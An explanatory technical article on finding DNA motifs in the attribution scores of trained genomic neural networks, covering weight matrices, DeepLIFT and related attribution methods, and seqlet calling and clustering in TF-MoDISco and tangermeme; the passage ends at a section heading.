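# Finding recurring patterns in the attribution scores of trained networks, and testing the tools that find them

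## DNA motifs, the networks that learn them, and attribution scores

Motif discovery from attribution scores is a family of techniques for finding the recurring input patterns that a trained neural network relies on. An attribution score measures how much one position of an input raised or lowered the network's output. The techniques cut the high-scoring stretches out of thousands of inputs, group similar ones, and report each group as a pattern.

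Researchers in gene regulation developed the approach and remain its heaviest users. *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues, 2018) describes their standard program, TF-MoDISco, in detail. In *JASPAR 2026*, Ovek Baydar, Rauluseviciute and colleagues (2025) present the latest release of JASPAR, a public database of DNA patterns that proteins bind. For this release, they trained 1,259 networks on human data and used TF-MoDISco to extract 353 patterns for 240 proteins. DNA is convenient for testing such tools because biologists had catalogued many of the patterns by other means before anyone trained a network on them.

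### Transcription factors and their motifs

DNA is a string over four letters, the bases A, C, G and T. Transcription factors are proteins that bind particular short DNA sequences and help control which genes are active. Humans have about 1,600 of them. Their binding sites are typically 6 to 20 base pairs long, according to *MetArea*, a paper on software for analysing such sites. A factor usually binds many similar sequences instead of one exact string. GATA1, for instance, binds both GATAA and GATTA. A factor's motif is the variable pattern its binding sites share.

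The usual way to write a motif down is to line up known sites and count. Take five invented sites for a GATA-like factor: AGATAA, TGATAA, AGATAG, AGATTA and CGATAA. Counting each base at each position gives the frequency matrix (often "PFM", for position frequency matrix):

| Base | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
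| T | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

To score new sequences, one converts the counts into a position weight matrix (PWM). Each entry is the logarithm of the base's probability at that position of the motif divided by its probability in ordinary DNA. A count of zero would give a weight of minus infinity, which five sites are too few to justify, so practitioners add a small "pseudocount" to every cell. With a pseudocount of 0.25, a base that occurs n times among the five sites has probability (n + 0.25)/6. If all four bases are equally common in the background, its weight is log₂[((n + 0.25)/6)/0.25]. Counts of 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0 then give weights of 1.81, 1.50, 1.12, −0.26 and −2.58.

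The score of a sequence is the sum of its weights. AGATAA scores about 9.5, which means it is roughly 750 times more probable under the motif model than under the background. Changing the T to a C, to give AGACAA, lowers the score to about 5.2, or about 35 times more probable than under the background.

Adding up the weights assumes that each position contributes to binding independently. Ovek Baydar and colleagues point out that real binding can depend on interactions between bases and on things outside the site, such as neighbouring proteins and how tightly the cell has packed the DNA. These are some of the reasons researchers use neural networks.

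The catalogues also have gaps. A 2018 survey found that more than a quarter of human transcription factors had no established motif. For *An expanded codebook of human transcription factor DNA-binding specificity*, Jolma, Laverty and colleagues (2026) then ran more than 4,000 experiments on 332 poorly characterised candidates and obtained motifs for 177 of them. Some of the rest probably do not recognise specific sequences. So when a pattern from a network matches nothing in a catalogue, it could be an error or a motif that nobody had recorded.

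### Networks that predict measurements from DNA

A sequence-to-function network takes a stretch of DNA as input and predicts the result of a laboratory measurement on it, such as how strongly a given transcription factor binds there, how accessible the DNA is to proteins, or how much RNA the cell makes from a nearby gene. Much of the binding data comes from ChIP-seq, an experiment that recovers the pieces of DNA that a chosen protein binds in living cells. ChIP-seq locates the binding only roughly and does not identify which DNA letters were responsible.

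Early networks gave yes-or-no answers. One of them, DeepSEA (2015), learned from 690 profiles of transcription factor binding and 125 of DNA accessibility, according to the survey *Deep learning for regulatory genomics*. Current networks predict "tracks", which have a value for each base or small bin of bases. AlphaGenome, introduced in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026), reads a million bases at once and predicts 5,930 tracks for human DNA. The smaller BPNet-family networks, which the JASPAR team used, take much shorter inputs and predict binding at each base.

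All of these need the DNA letters converted to numbers. One-hot encoding turns a sequence into a table with four rows, one for each base, and a column for each position. Each column has a 1 in the row of the base at that position and 0s in the other three rows. A sequence of 1,000 bases becomes a 4 × 1,000 table.

Many of these networks begin with a convolutional layer, a set of small weight tables called filters. Each filter slides along the encoded sequence, and at every position it multiplies its weights by the 1s and 0s beneath it and adds up the results. This is the same arithmetic as scoring a site with a weight matrix, which led people to assume that each filter in a trained network would be a motif.

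### Three ways of scoring the input

Attribution methods work on one sequence and one output number at a time. If a network predicts a track, the user must first reduce it to a single number. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* that the choice of how to do this can strongly affect the scores.

The most direct method is *in silico* mutagenesis, which changes one base in the input, runs the network again, and records how far the output moves. Repeating this for all three possible substitutes at every position maps the effect of every single-base change. Avsec and colleagues applied the method near *TAL1*, a gene that certain mutations, including a small insertion, switch on in a form of leukaemia. In the normal sequence, no mutation within 40 bases of the insertion site changed the gene's predicted activity. In the sequence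 with the insertion, mutations at the insertion did change it, and the sensitive bases formed a motif for the factor MYB, as earlier laboratory work had found. The drawback is the amount of computation, since a 1,000-base input needs 3,000 extra runs of the network.

Gradient × input is much cheaper. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one nudges each entry of the one-hot table, and a single backward pass through the network yields it for all entries together. Multiplying by the input wipes out the entries for absent bases and leaves one score per position. (The discarded gradients have a use of their own, as "hypothetical scores" for bases that might have stood there.)

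*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes DeepLIFT, which instead explains why a network's output differs from its output for a neutral reference input. If the output is t and the reference output is t⁰, the contributions of all the inputs must add up to t − t⁰. To divide up that difference, DeepLIFT defines a multiplier for each connection, which is a contribution divided by the change in the input that caused it. In a linear step, the multiplier is the weight. In a nonlinear step with a single input, under the Rescale rule, it is the change in the step's output divided by the change in its input. DeepLIFT multiplies these multipliers along each path from output back to input and sums over all the paths, much as the chain rule does for derivatives.

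A toy network, adapted from one in the DeepLIFT paper, shows the difference. The input x₁ is 1 if a certain G is in place in one GATA site and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is defined the same way for a second site. The output is x₁ + x₂, capped at 1.5. To produce it, the network computes z = 1.5 − x₁ − x₂, then h = max(0, z), and outputs 1.5 − h. The reference input has neither G, so its output is 0.

With both sites present, z falls by 2, from 1.5 at the reference to −0.5, and h falls by 1.5, from 1.5 to 0. The multiplier from z to h is therefore −1.5/−2 = 0.75. Each G changes z by −1, so it contributes −0.75 to h and +0.75 to the output.

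| Score for each G that is present | One site present (output 1) | Both sites present (output 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| *In silico* mutagenesis | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT | 1 | 0.75 |

The methods agree when there is one site. When there are two, the output is at its maximum, so the gradient and the gradient × input scores are zero at both sites. Mutagenesis underestimates both sites because mutating one G leaves the other, which still produces most of the output. Only the DeepLIFT scores add up to the full output of 1.5. In the paper's version of the example, where the maximum is 1, mutagenesis also gives both sites a score of zero.

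DeepLIFT's drawback is that its scores depend on the reference, which the user must choose. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results with an input that holds the average frequency of each base at every position, and with averaging over shuffled copies of the original sequence. The methods disagree much more on real networks than on the toy example. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, compared five of them on the same trained networks and found average rank correlations below 0.4 for every pair.

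### Why single filters were not enough

Attribution scores describe one sequence at a time. To find the general patterns a network had learned, researchers at first looked at its filters, following the example of DeepBind, a 2015 network with a single convolutional layer. According to *Deep Motif* (Lanchantin, Singh and colleagues, 2016), DeepBind's developers found where each filter responded most strongly in the positive test sequences, cut out those stretches, and counted their bases to make a weight matrix.

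Lanchantin and colleagues objected that the result depends on which test sequences are used. They instead started from an input with 0.25 in every cell, adjusted it until the network's predicted probability of binding peaked, and read the motif off the optimised input. Of the 57 motifs they could check, 36 matched JASPAR, though at a very lenient threshold (a false discovery rate of up to 0.5). The method yields only one optimised input for each predicted class, which is awkward if the network has learned several motifs.

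The few studies that systematically compared filters with a database of known motifs found significant matches for fewer than half of the filters. The rest may have held new motifs or pieces of known ones.

Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, investigated which networks learn whole motifs in their first-layer filters, and why. They suspected that the difference came from max-pooling, a step that divides a filter's scores into windows and keeps only the highest score in each, discarding its exact position. Suppose that one filter detects GTG and another detects CAC. If the windows are narrow, the next layer can still distinguish CACGTG from GTGCAC, or from the same fragments three bases apart. It can combine parts into whole motifs, so first-layer filters don't need to learn more than parts. If the windows are wide,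 the order and spacing are lost, and the network can predict well only if single filters capture whole motifs.

To test this, Koo and Eddy generated 25,000 random sequences of 200 bases and planted one to five motifs in each, chosen from the motifs of 12 transcription factors. The networks' task was to identify which of the 12 factors had motifs in each sequence. Every network had 30 first-layer filters, each 19 bases wide, and a second convolutional layer. They varied the width of the first pooling window and adjusted the second to keep the input to later layers the same size. Accuracy here means the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

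| First pooling window | Accuracy | Filters matching any JASPAR motif | Filters matching a planted motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pooling) | 0.972 | 24% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.966 | 24% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 45% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.964 | 99% | 97% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 99% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.958 | 89% | 88% |

The network with no pooling and the network with a pooling window of 25 are equally accurate, but nearly all the filters in the second are whole motifs and almost none in the first are. Accuracy therefore can't be used to tell the two kinds of network apart. The third column shows that checking filters against a database can mislead, since about a quarter of the unpooled network's filters resembled some catalogued motif but hardly any resembled a motif that was actually in the data.

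In the unpooled network, the whole motifs appeared in the second layer, where 85% of filters matched a planted motif. When Koo and Eddy inserted another convolutional layer before the first pooling, the whole motifs moved up to the third layer. They could also bring whole motifs back to the first layer without wide pooling, by narrowing the second-layer filters to a single position so that they could no longer combine neighbouring fragments. This raised the share of first-layer filters that matched planted motifs to 75%, even with a pooling window of 2.

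Even when filters learned whole motifs, several often learned slightly different versions of the same one. Koo and Eddy caution that the number of copies does not show how important a motif is. In their data, that number seemed to reflect how easily training finds the motif from a random start.

The pattern held on real human DNA, with ChIP-seq data for the same 12 factors. The true motifs in these data are unknown, so the comparison used each factor's catalogued motif. Without pooling, 2% of filters matched, compared with 75% with a pooling window of 25. This time, accuracy fell from 0.918 to 0.903 as the filters became more readable, but raising the number of filters from 30 to 120 reversed the drop.

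So one can build a network whose filters are readable, but that does not help with the many networks already trained for accuracy alone. In a review of the field seven years later, Nagai and colleagues still conclude that first-layer filters do not reliably learn motifs unless the architecture favors this.

TF-MoDISco finds motifs by clustering high-scoring segments of the input sequences rather than by interpreting filters. Shrikumar and colleagues had noticed the same redundancy among filters and attributed it to many neurons cooperating to represent one pattern. An input base's attribution score already combines the effects of all those neurons, because the backward pass sums over every path between that base and the output. If three filters each hold a fragment of a GATA site, the scores should still be high across the whole site. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore expected each cluster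 to give one whole motif, and each motif to appear only once.

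## Choosing the stretches of sequence to cluster

A seqlet is a short stretch of one input sequence whose attribution scores are high enough for the program to pass it on for clustering. Only seqlets can contribute to a pattern, so if none of a motif's sites become seqlets, the motif will be absent from the results. A reader will not be able to tell from those results whether the network failed to learn the motif or the program left out its sites.

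There is no agreed rule for where to make the cut. tangermeme's *Seqlet Calling and Downstream Analyses*, a worked example from a software package for analysing DNA networks, calls the task "somewhat subjective". Defining seqlets as short and unbroken also assumes something about what a network learns. If a network relies partly on the proportion of G and C across a thousand bases, each base may have a tiny score, and no seqlet will capture the effect.

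### Hypothetical scores

TF-MoDISco uses two tables of scores for each input. One contains the attribution scores of the bases present in the sequence. The other contains hypothetical scores, which estimate the score that each of the four bases would receive if it were at a given position.

With gradient × input, the second table requires no extra computation. Shrikumar and colleagues keep the gradients for absent bases, which multiplying by the input would discard. If a mutation would not change the gradient much, the gradient for an absent G is close to the score the G would get if it were present.

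For DeepLIFT, the multipliers play the same part. The contribution of an input is its difference from the reference, Δx, times its multiplier m. To get a hypothetical contribution, one keeps the multiplier from the actual input and substitutes the difference for the hypothetical input, Δxʰ:

C(hypothetical) ≈ Δxʰ × m

DNA needs one more step. The reference usually has a fraction in each of the four rows of the one-hot table, so all four rows differ from it, and their contributions must all go to the one base that is present. If the reference frequencies are r and the multipliers are m, the hypothetical score of base b works out as

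h_b = m_b − (r_A m_A + r_C m_C + r_G m_G + r_T m_T)

Here is an invented position where the actual base is T and every reference frequency is 0.25:

| Base | Multiplier | Hypothetical score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| C | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| G | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| T (present) | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The hypothetical scores show that a G in place of the T would have raised the output, so the position can matter even though the T's attribution score is zero. Shrikumar and colleagues compare this to autocomplete and report that TF-MoDISco gave better results with hypothetical scores than without.

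Hypothetical scores help when the program compares seqlets. GATAA and GATAG are both GATA1 sites, but they differ in the fifth letter, so their actual scores at that position are in different rows of the table. Their hypothetical scores there should be much more alike.

*In silico* mutagenesis can also supply hypothetical scores. It measures each mutation against the actual base, so the actual base's effect is zero. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) and *Species-aware DNA language models capture regulatory elements and their evolution* both subtract the mean effect at each position, which gives the actual base a score too.

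Hypothetical scores computed from gradients or multipliers can be wrong, because a mutation may change the gradient. In the earlier toy network whose output cannot exceed 1.5, when only one of the two GATA sites is present, the missing G at the other site has a hypothetical score of 1 with both DeepLIFT and gradient × input. Once the G is in place, its actual score is 0.75 with DeepLIFT and 0 with gradient × input.

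### How TF-MoDISco picks seqlets

TF-MoDISco uses only the actual scores to choose which stretches become seqlets, adding them up in a window that slides along the sequence one base at a time. The default window is 21 bases wide, according to the documentation of tangermeme's *seqlet* module, which includes a reimplementation of the procedure. The scores keep their signs when they are added, so a site that raises the output and a close neighbour that lowers it can cancel out, and the program may miss both.

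To decide which sums are large enough, the program needs a null distribution, the sums to expect where there is no motif. The user can provide one by computing attribution scores on shuffled sequences that preserve how often each pair of adjacent bases occurs. Otherwise, on the assumption that most small sums are noise, the program fits a Laplace distribution, which has an exponential tail on each side of its peak. It centres the sums on their most common value and treats the two tails separately.

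In the positive tail, the probability that noise exceeds a sum s is e^(−λs). The program fits this curve separately at every fifth percentile of the positive sums, from the 5th to the 95th. If a fraction q of the positive sums lies below s_q, the fit gives λ = −ln(1 − q)/s_q. The program keeps the largest of the 19 values of λ, which gives the curve that falls fastest.

Suppose that the median sum is 0.05 but the 95th percentile is 1.0, because some windows contain motifs. The median gives λ = 13.9 and the 95th percentile gives λ = 3.0. Noise would exceed a sum of 0.5 in about one in 1,000 windows if λ were 13.9, but in 22% of windows if λ were 3.0, and many real sites would then look like noise. According to kundajelab's *Releases*, the developers' notes on successive versions of TF-MoDISco, an older version had a similar problem, in that its fitted curve often lay above the true distribution.

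The next step converts the comparison into a false discovery rate, the share of accepted windows that are probably noise. The program labels windows from the actual data 1 and windows from the null 0, gives the two groups equal total weight, and fits an isotonic regression, the best-fitting curve that never falls as the window sum rises. The curve's height at any sum estimates the share of windows that come from the actual data. The threshold is the smallest sum at which the null's share falls to the target, by default 20%.

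Earlier versions lumped together everything above a threshold. The following invented counts, from equal numbers of actual and null windows, show what was wrong with that:

| Window sum | Actual windows | Null windows | Null's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| Above 0.6 | 125 | 1 | 0.8% |

The old method would accept a threshold of 0.4, because 16 null windows and 200 actual ones score above it, a ratio of 8%. But a quarter of the windows just above 0.4 come from the null. Isotonic regression estimates this share at each level, which gives a threshold of 0.5.

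The developers also raised the default target from 5% to 20%, because the stricter setting tended to miss weak binding sites even when the null distribution fitted well. *Species-aware DNA language models* and *De novo distillation of thermodynamic affinity from deep learning regulatory sequence models* still used 5%.

After setting the thresholds, the program takes the window with the largest absolute sum in each sequence. It adds 10 bases on each side to make a 41-base seqlet, then discards every window whose seqlet would overlap this one by more than half. It repeats these steps with the remaining windows until none is left. If the network predicts several outputs, the program does this for each and then removes overlaps between the lists in the same way, keeping the higher-scoring seqlet.

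Two sites can therefore become separate seqlets only if their windows start more than 20 bases apart. If they are closer, the weaker site ends up in the stronger one's flank or in no seqlet at all. Narrower windows can separate closer sites but cause other errors. When tangermeme's *Tutorial A4* cut the window from 21 bases to 11, the seqlets became shorter, but the program also started calling low-scoring stretches beside the real motifs as seqlets. Users have chosen different widths. *De novo distillation* used 20-base windows with 5-base flanks, which makes 30-base seqlets, and *Species-aware DNA language models* used 8-base windows with 3-base flanks, which makes 14-base seqlets.

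### Seqlets from pure noise

If fewer than 3% of all windows pass the threshold set by the false discovery rate, TF-MoDISco lowers the threshold until 3% do. If more than 20% pass, it raises the threshold until only 20% do. For both adjustments, it ranks windows by absolute score, so positive and negative windows share one cutoff unless the user asks for separate ones.

The upper limit can remove real sites from inputs that contain many of them, and the lower limit guarantees seqlets even when there is nothing to find. If the attribution scores are pure noise and the user has supplied a null from shuffled sequences, the actual and null windows have the same distribution, the isotonic curve stays near 50%, and almost no windows pass. The program then admits the top 3% anyway. With 1,000 inputs of 400 bases, that is 11,400 of 380,000 windows. Each seqlet can rule out at most 41 window positions,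 so the program returns at least 278 seqlets even from noise, and finding seqlets is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything.

tangermeme's tutorial shows the same thing on a small scale. It plants two motifs for the factor AP-1 and one for YY1 in a random sequence of 2,000 bases and computes DeepLIFT-style scores from Beluga, a network in the DeepSEA family. The motifs occupy 29 bases in all. TF-MoDISco's procedure returns 19 seqlets of 41 bases. The top three, with sums of 0.79, 0.69 and 0.62, contain the planted motifs. The fourth has a sum of only 0.15, and the tutorial puts it and the rest down to the minimum share of windows that must pass.

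This is partly deliberate. Schreiber (2026), in *Tangermeme*, explains that TF-MoDISco calls too many seqlets because later quality checks can easily discard the bad ones, and calls wide ones because later steps can split them. Those steps can't recover a site missed at this stage. The design makes sense within TF-MoDISco, but anyone who uses the seqlets without the later steps, say to count binding sites, has to filter them first.

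### Limits on where and how many

By default, TF-MoDISco analyses only the middle 400 bases of each input, so sites outside that region are never compared with a threshold. Its developers chose this limit for speed, according to tfmodisco-lite's *faster modisco lite* page. For a BPNet-style network with 2,114-base inputs, the region covers 19% of the sequence. Users can widen it, but this sometimes causes problems. *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences* masked the protein-coding parts of its inputs, which left long runs of zero scores, and TF-MoDISco would not run on the whole sequences. The researchers instead split them into regions of 100 bases and analysed each region separately. The Laplace fit is a likely cause of the failure, since λ is infinite if any of the percentiles is zero.

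The number of seqlets is also capped, because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of seqlets. Early versions kept the 20,000 most important seqlets for each output. A later version instead kept the first 20,000 in each broad group, in roughly the order of the input sequences. In the release notes, a developer reports having only recently noticed this, but was reluctant to return to ranking by importance because it might leave out weaker motifs. The order of the input file can therefore affect the result. If the file is sorted by chromosome, for example, the cap may exclude seqlets from the last chromosomes.

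A high enough cap may remove the problem. In *Machine-guided design of cell-type-targeting cis-regulatory elements*, runs with 100,000 seqlets and with a million gave equivalent results. *ChromBPNet*, which covers networks that predict how accessible DNA is, used 50,000 seqlets to check for known artefacts and a million for the full search.

### Newer seqlet callers

The tangermeme package has its own method, the recursive caller, which defines a seqlet as a span whose total score is significantly high compared with a null distribution. Every shorter span inside it must be significant too, down to a minimum length of four bases. This second condition prevents a seqlet from including weak flanks just because its core scores very high.

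The null distribution comes from the attribution scores themselves. The caller sorts all the scores into 1,000 bins and finds the fraction f(j) that falls in each bin j. For a span of L bases, the probability of a total of k is then

A_L(k) = Σ_j A_(L−1)(k − j) f(j), with A_1 = f

A span of L bases totals k if its first L − 1 bases total k − j and the last one adds j. This calculation treats the scores at neighbouring positions as independent. The p-value is the sum of the probabilities of all totals above the observed one. The caller computes it for every span of 4 to 25 bases and keeps the longest non-overlapping spans that qualify.

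Schreiber compared the two callers on 100 random sequences of 2,114 bases, each with the MYC motif CACGTG planted in the middle. The attribution scores came from a BPNet network trained on MYC binding. The recursive caller's calls were shorter than TF-MoDISco's fixed-length ones. Both callers called more than the planted site, but TF-MoDISco's calls covered far more of each sequence, even when Schreiber loosened the recursive caller's p-value threshold from its default of 0.01 to 0.125.

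Schreiber then treated the six planted bases as the right answer and measured precision (the share of called bases that were in the motif) and recall (the share of motif bases that were called). Varying the recursive caller's p-value threshold traded precision against recall, and TF-MoDISco fell close to the resulting curve, so on this test the recursive caller mostly offers a different balance of errors. Neither method could have scored very high on precision. A 41-base call around a six-base motif has a precision of at most 15%, and CACGTG occurs by chance about once in every two random sequences of this length. Schreiber acknowledges that calls at these chance copies would be correct but count as errors for both methods.

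The recursive caller tends to cut seqlets too short. In the tutorial's sequence with three planted motifs, it found all three, but its calls were 4, 5 and 6 bases long for motifs of 9 or 10 bases. It made only two other calls, both with sums close to zero. More data seems to help it make longer calls. On 9,958 real stretches of DNA where MYC binds, the five most significant calls were 16 to 19 bases long, including two extra bases the user requested on each side. Motifs with several unimportant bases in the middle are still a problem, because one non-significant inner span is enough to split the call.

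The explicit definition can also admit seqlets from noise. At the default threshold, about 1% of four-base spans would pass by chance, or about 21 overlapping spans in a sequence of 2,114 bases. Unlike with TF-MoDISco, the user can reduce this number by tightening the threshold, because there is no minimum number of spans that must pass.

TF-MINDI, a package that groups seqlets by their resemblance to known motifs, now offers six methods for extracting them. It used tangermeme's caller until an update restricted that caller to positive seqlets, a change TF-MINDI's developers disagreed with. According to the documentation for *tfmindi.pp.extract_seqlets*, the new default method smooths the scores, divides each sequence's scores by their 99th percentile, and runs the recursive caller on the absolute values. The scaling should help find sites in sequences with weak scores, but it will also magnify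 the noise in sequences that have no sites.

One alternative, "hysteresis", starts a seqlet only where the score is very high and extends it while the score stays above a lower threshold, which should preserve more of the flanks. Another looks for stretches that stand out from their surroundings, and a third removes noise with wavelets before choosing a cutoff. The last fits known motifs directly to the scores, so it cannot find a motif missing from the user's list.

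TF-MInDi's *Changelog* also records a bug that came with the tangermeme code. The code added up the null distribution incorrectly, so no p-value could fall below the share of positions in the lowest bin, raised to the power of the minimum length. In small datasets that share is tiny, and fixing the bug changed the number of seqlets in two test sets by only one each. But the bins span the full range of scores, so a single extreme score in a large dataset can put most positions in the lowest bin. With 74% of positions in that bin, the smallest possible p-value was about 0.3. Any stricter threshold returned no seqlets, and a slightly looser one returned nearly everything.

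## Clustering seqlets into patterns

After extracting seqlets, TF-MoDISco has to group those that contain the same motif, without being given the number of motifs. Two sites for one factor can differ in several letters, sit at different positions within their 41-base seqlets, and lie on opposite strands of the DNA. The program therefore has to align two seqlets before comparing them, and there are about 200 million pairs for 20,000 seqlets and 500 billion for a million.

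Shrikumar and colleagues describe the procedure as it stood in version 0.5.6.5. Current versions keep its main steps.

### Grouping seqlets by their effect

Before comparing sequences, the program sorts the seqlets into broad groups, called metaclusters, by how they affect the network's outputs. If a network predicts the binding of two factors, each seqlet has two total scores, which may be on different scales. The program replaces each score with its percentile among the absolute scores and restores the sign, so 0.95 means a positive score that is larger in absolute value than 95% of the others.

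Each metacluster corresponds to a list with one number per output: 1 if the seqlets must raise that output, −1 if they must lower it, and 0 if any effect will do. Two outputs allow nine such lists, and ten allow 59,049. The program drops every list that fits fewer than 100 seqlets or 1% of them, whichever is smaller, then assigns each seqlet to the most specific remaining list that fits it. For example, a seqlet that raises the binding of both factors goes into (1, 1). If that list was dropped, the seqlet goes into (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on which of its two scores is larger.

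tfmodisco-lite, the rewritten version that most people now use, has only two metaclusters, for seqlets with positive and negative scores. In either version, the later steps never compare seqlets from different metaclusters. If a motif raises the output in some sequences and lowers it in others, the program will report it twice.

A pattern can be in the negative group without being the motif of a repressor, a protein that turns genes down. In *The evolution of gene regulation in mammalian cerebellum development*, the network sorted sequences into classes, so a motif that activates genes in one class counted as evidence against the others. The researchers judged that most negative patterns arose this way and analysed only the positive ones.

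### Measuring how similar two seqlets are

Aligning every pair of seqlets would take too long, so the program first uses gapped k-mers, which need no alignment, to find seqlets that are likely to be similar. A gapped k-mer is a short string in which some positions can hold any base. For example, GA·AA matches both GATAA and GACAA.

The program finds the gapped k-mers in each seqlet and scores each match by adding up the hypothetical scores of its fixed bases. If the bases of a GATAA site have scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, then GA·AA scores 1.6, because the T falls in the gap. This gives each seqlet a list of totals, one for each possible gapped k-mer. The program compares two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they have no k-mers in common. It also tries the reverse complement of one seqlet, which is how the same stretch reads on the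 opposite strand (GATAA becomes TTATC), and keeps the higher similarity.

These lists record which fragments a seqlet contains but not where they are. The program then compares seqlets more carefully by aligning each one with only its 500 nearest neighbours on this coarse measure. With 20,000 seqlets, that requires at most 10 million alignments.

Shrikumar and colleagues originally scored each alignment by the correlation between the two sets of attribution scores. They found that a single large value could dominate the result, and they illustrate the problem by comparing the scores (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1) with two alternatives:

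| Alternative | Positions that agree | Pearson correlation | Continuous Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 of 7 | 0.98 | 4/11 ≈ 0.36 |
| (−1, −1, −2, 0, −1, −1, −1) | 6 of 7 | 0.87 | 7/11 ≈ 0.64 |

Correlation is higher for the first alternative, which agrees only at the peak, because the calculation multiplies the scores at each position. The shared 4 therefore contributes 16, while a shared −1 contributes 1. The calculation also subtracts the mean, but the order would still be wrong without that step, with values of 0.80 and 0.60.

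The last column shows the measure that replaced correlation. Ordinary Jaccard similarity compares two sets by dividing the number of items they share by the number of items in either. The continuous version defines an "intersection" and a "union" for a pair of numbers:

x ∩ y = min(|x|, |y|) × sign(x) × sign(y)

x ∪ y = max(|x|, |y|)

Continuous Jaccard(v, w) = Σᵢ (vᵢ ∩ wᵢ) / Σᵢ (vᵢ ∪ wᵢ)

In the example, the larger absolute values at the seven positions are 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1 and 1 for both alternatives, so both denominators are 11. The first alternative shares only the 4, so its similarity is 4/11. The second shares every value except the 4, so its similarity is (1 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1)/11 = 7/11. Two identical score tables have a similarity of 1, and a table compared with a copy whose signs are all reversed has a similarity of −1.

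The real comparison uses both the actual and the hypothetical scores, each as a table with four rows. The program first divides each table by the sum of its absolute values, because otherwise a seqlet and an exact copy with doubled scores would have a similarity of only 0.5. In the example, this scaling would change the similarities to 0.22 and 0.47 but not their order. The program then slides one seqlet along the other, on both strands, and keeps the highest similarity among the positions where they overlap by at least 70%. For 41-base seqlets, this requires about 50 alignments per pair.

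Because of the scaling, this measure compares only the shapes of the score profiles, so a weak site and a strong site can join the same cluster. Agreement at many positions also raises the similarity more than agreement at one important position. That is sensible if individual scores are noisy, but it can hide a real difference between sites. Suppose that sites for two related factors share five bases that score 0.1 each and differ in a sixth base, which scores 0.5 in both. On the actual scores, their cosine similarity is 0.17 and their continuous Jaccard similarity is 0.33.

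The alignment also allows no gaps, which is a problem for motifs made of two halves with a variable distance between them. If each half is three bases long and carries half of the total score, and the halves are three bases apart in one seqlet and six in another, only one half can line up at a time. The similarity is then 0.5/1.5, or one third, even though both seqlets contain both halves. The program is therefore likely to report a separate pattern for each common spacing, and users have to recognise that these patterns are versions of the same motif.

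The program also uses the two similarity measures to filter out noise. For each seqlet, it computes the rank correlation between the coarse and fine similarities to the seqlet's neighbours. It discards the seqlet if the correlation is below 0.15, because Shrikumar and colleagues noticed that such seqlets tended to look like noise.

### From similarities to clusters

A fixed similarity cutoff would not suit every motif. Sites for a motif with little variation may have similarities of 0.8 to one another, while sites for a looser motif may reach only 0.4. To handle this, the program uses the closeness measure from t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data as a flat map, but does not cluster on the map itself.

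It first turns each similarity x into a distance d, which is 0 for identical seqlets and goes to infinity as the similarity falls to zero:

d = log(2/x − 1)

Each seqlet i then divides a total probability of 1 among its neighbours, giving neighbour j a share proportional to exp(−βᵢd). A larger βᵢ gives more of the probability to the closest neighbours. For example, a neighbour at similarity 0.8 gets 2.7 times the share of one at 0.4 when βᵢ = 1, and 51 times the share when βᵢ = 4.

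The program chooses βᵢ separately for each seqlet, so that the shares have a perplexity of 10. Perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours that receive a substantial share, and it is exactly k if k neighbours divide the probability equally. A seqlet in a crowded region gets a large β and links only to very similar seqlets, while one in a sparse region also links to less similar ones. Shrikumar and colleagues chose 10 because it worked well for separating small clusters. The clusters can't be arbitrarily small, because a seqlet with only four others from the same motif must still spread its probability over about ten neighbours, and some of its links will lead to other motifs or to noise.

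The program gives each pair of seqlets a single link strength by averaging their shares for each other and dividing by the number of seqlets. This produces a network whose link strengths add up to 1. The program can then find clusters by community detection, which looks for groups whose members have stronger links to one another than chance would produce. Modularity is the usual measure of this excess.

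Modularity decides when two groups should become one. If groups a and b have shares Kₐ and K_b of the total link strength, then chance alone would put KₐK_b between them. Merging them raises modularity if the actual strength between them, Eₐb, is greater:

Eₐb > Kₐ × K_b

Two groups that each hold 10% of the total link strength should merge if more than 10% of each group's link strength goes to the other. For two groups that each hold 0.1%, the threshold is only 0.1%. Rare motifs are therefore easier to merge by mistake than common ones.

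TF-MoDISco originally used the Louvain algorithm to search for the best grouping. Louvain starts from a random order and gave somewhat unstable clusters on these data, so the program ran it 200 times and calculated the fraction of runs in which each pair of seqlets landed in the same cluster. It then clustered again using those fractions as the new link strengths, trying new random seeds until 50 in a row brought no improvement.

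Version 0.5.6 added a newer algorithm, Leiden, whose developers had shown that Louvain can produce very poorly connected groups. Averaging over many runs did not work well with Leiden, so the program runs it from 50 random seeds and keeps the result with the highest modularity. tfmodisco-lite uses only Leiden. Some users reduce the number of runs to save time, and *Species-aware DNA language models capture regulatory elements and their evolution* used three.

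The same version also let users start from clusters found by MEME, an older program that looks for recurring motifs in sequences without using attribution scores. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that MEME can be much more sensitive when run on the seqlets than on the full sequences, because seqlets are very likely to contain motifs.

### Averaging, splitting and merging

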